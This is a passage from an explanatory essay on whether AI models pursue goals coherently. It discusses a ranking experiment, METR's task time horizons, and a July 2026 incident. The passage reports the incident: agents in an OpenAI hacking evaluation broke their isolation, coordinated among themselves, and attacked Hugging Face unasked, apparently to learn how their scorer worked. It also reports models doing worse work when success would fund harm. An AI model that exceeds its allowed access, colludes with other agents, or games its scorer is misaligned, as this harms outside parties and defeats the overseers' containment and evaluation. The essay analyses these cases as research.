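The result in the first row is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the prompt could change how well the models wrote, and that the judges could detect the difference. Models did somewhat worse work when success would fund something harmful, so consequences can affect their work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the effect did not depend on a model's own ranking.

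The experiment doesn't prove that the models have no real preferences, since a professional translator might also do equally good work for a charity she likes and one she doesn't. But it does show that a model can rank outcomes very consistently when asked, yet make no extra effort to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Forecasters tend not to distinguish between ranking outcomes consistently and working to bring them about.

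### Staying on course for hours

None of these tests measures whether a model can pursue one objective through a long series of actions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, comes closer with its 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction that METR published in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which hardly affects the trend. By May 2026 the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer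 than 16 hours.

A long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. Suppose each minute of human work is a separate step, every step has to succeed, and the model can't fix its mistakes. GPT-4 would then need to get each step right about 82 percent of the time to have a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 would need about 99.7 percent to reach 214 minutes. Real models can fix some of their mistakes, so they can be somewhat less reliable at each step, but they have to keep track of the objective while they recover.

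AI companies are competing to build models that stay coherent for longer, and METR's figures suggest that they are succeeding. The hot mess theory can still be true, though a commenter on the LessWrong post thought this progress made it absurd. By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, and those failures may be erratic. As models improve, they can complete longer tasks while a growing share of their remaining error comes from variance, as with the nearly perfect model in the table.

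The time horizon is the more relevant of the two measures for forecasting dangerous plans, because such a plan needs to work only once. But it covers only objectives that someone else has set. A model that works for hours on a programming task can keep pursuing a goal it was given, but it may have no goal that lasts from one task to the next.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

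Hundreds of these agents worked together on an objective their operators had not intended, so they were not a hot mess in the sense of taking actions that serve no purpose. But some 500 others didn't take part, which means behaviour varied a great deal between agents in the same evaluation. Comparing the agents with one another would have shown much inconsistency, even though following the attack from beginning to end would have shown sustained pursuit of a goal.

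METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. This is an unusual motive for breaking into a company, but it isn't arbitrary, because knowing how a scorer works helps an agent get the high scores that reinforcement learning rewards. It is also much narrower than the general malice of the models with emergent misalignment.

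It remains unclear whether the agents wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake or as a means to a better score. The same question arose about the key in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment. A similar test would be to give agents a task that nobody scores and see whether they still look for a scorer.
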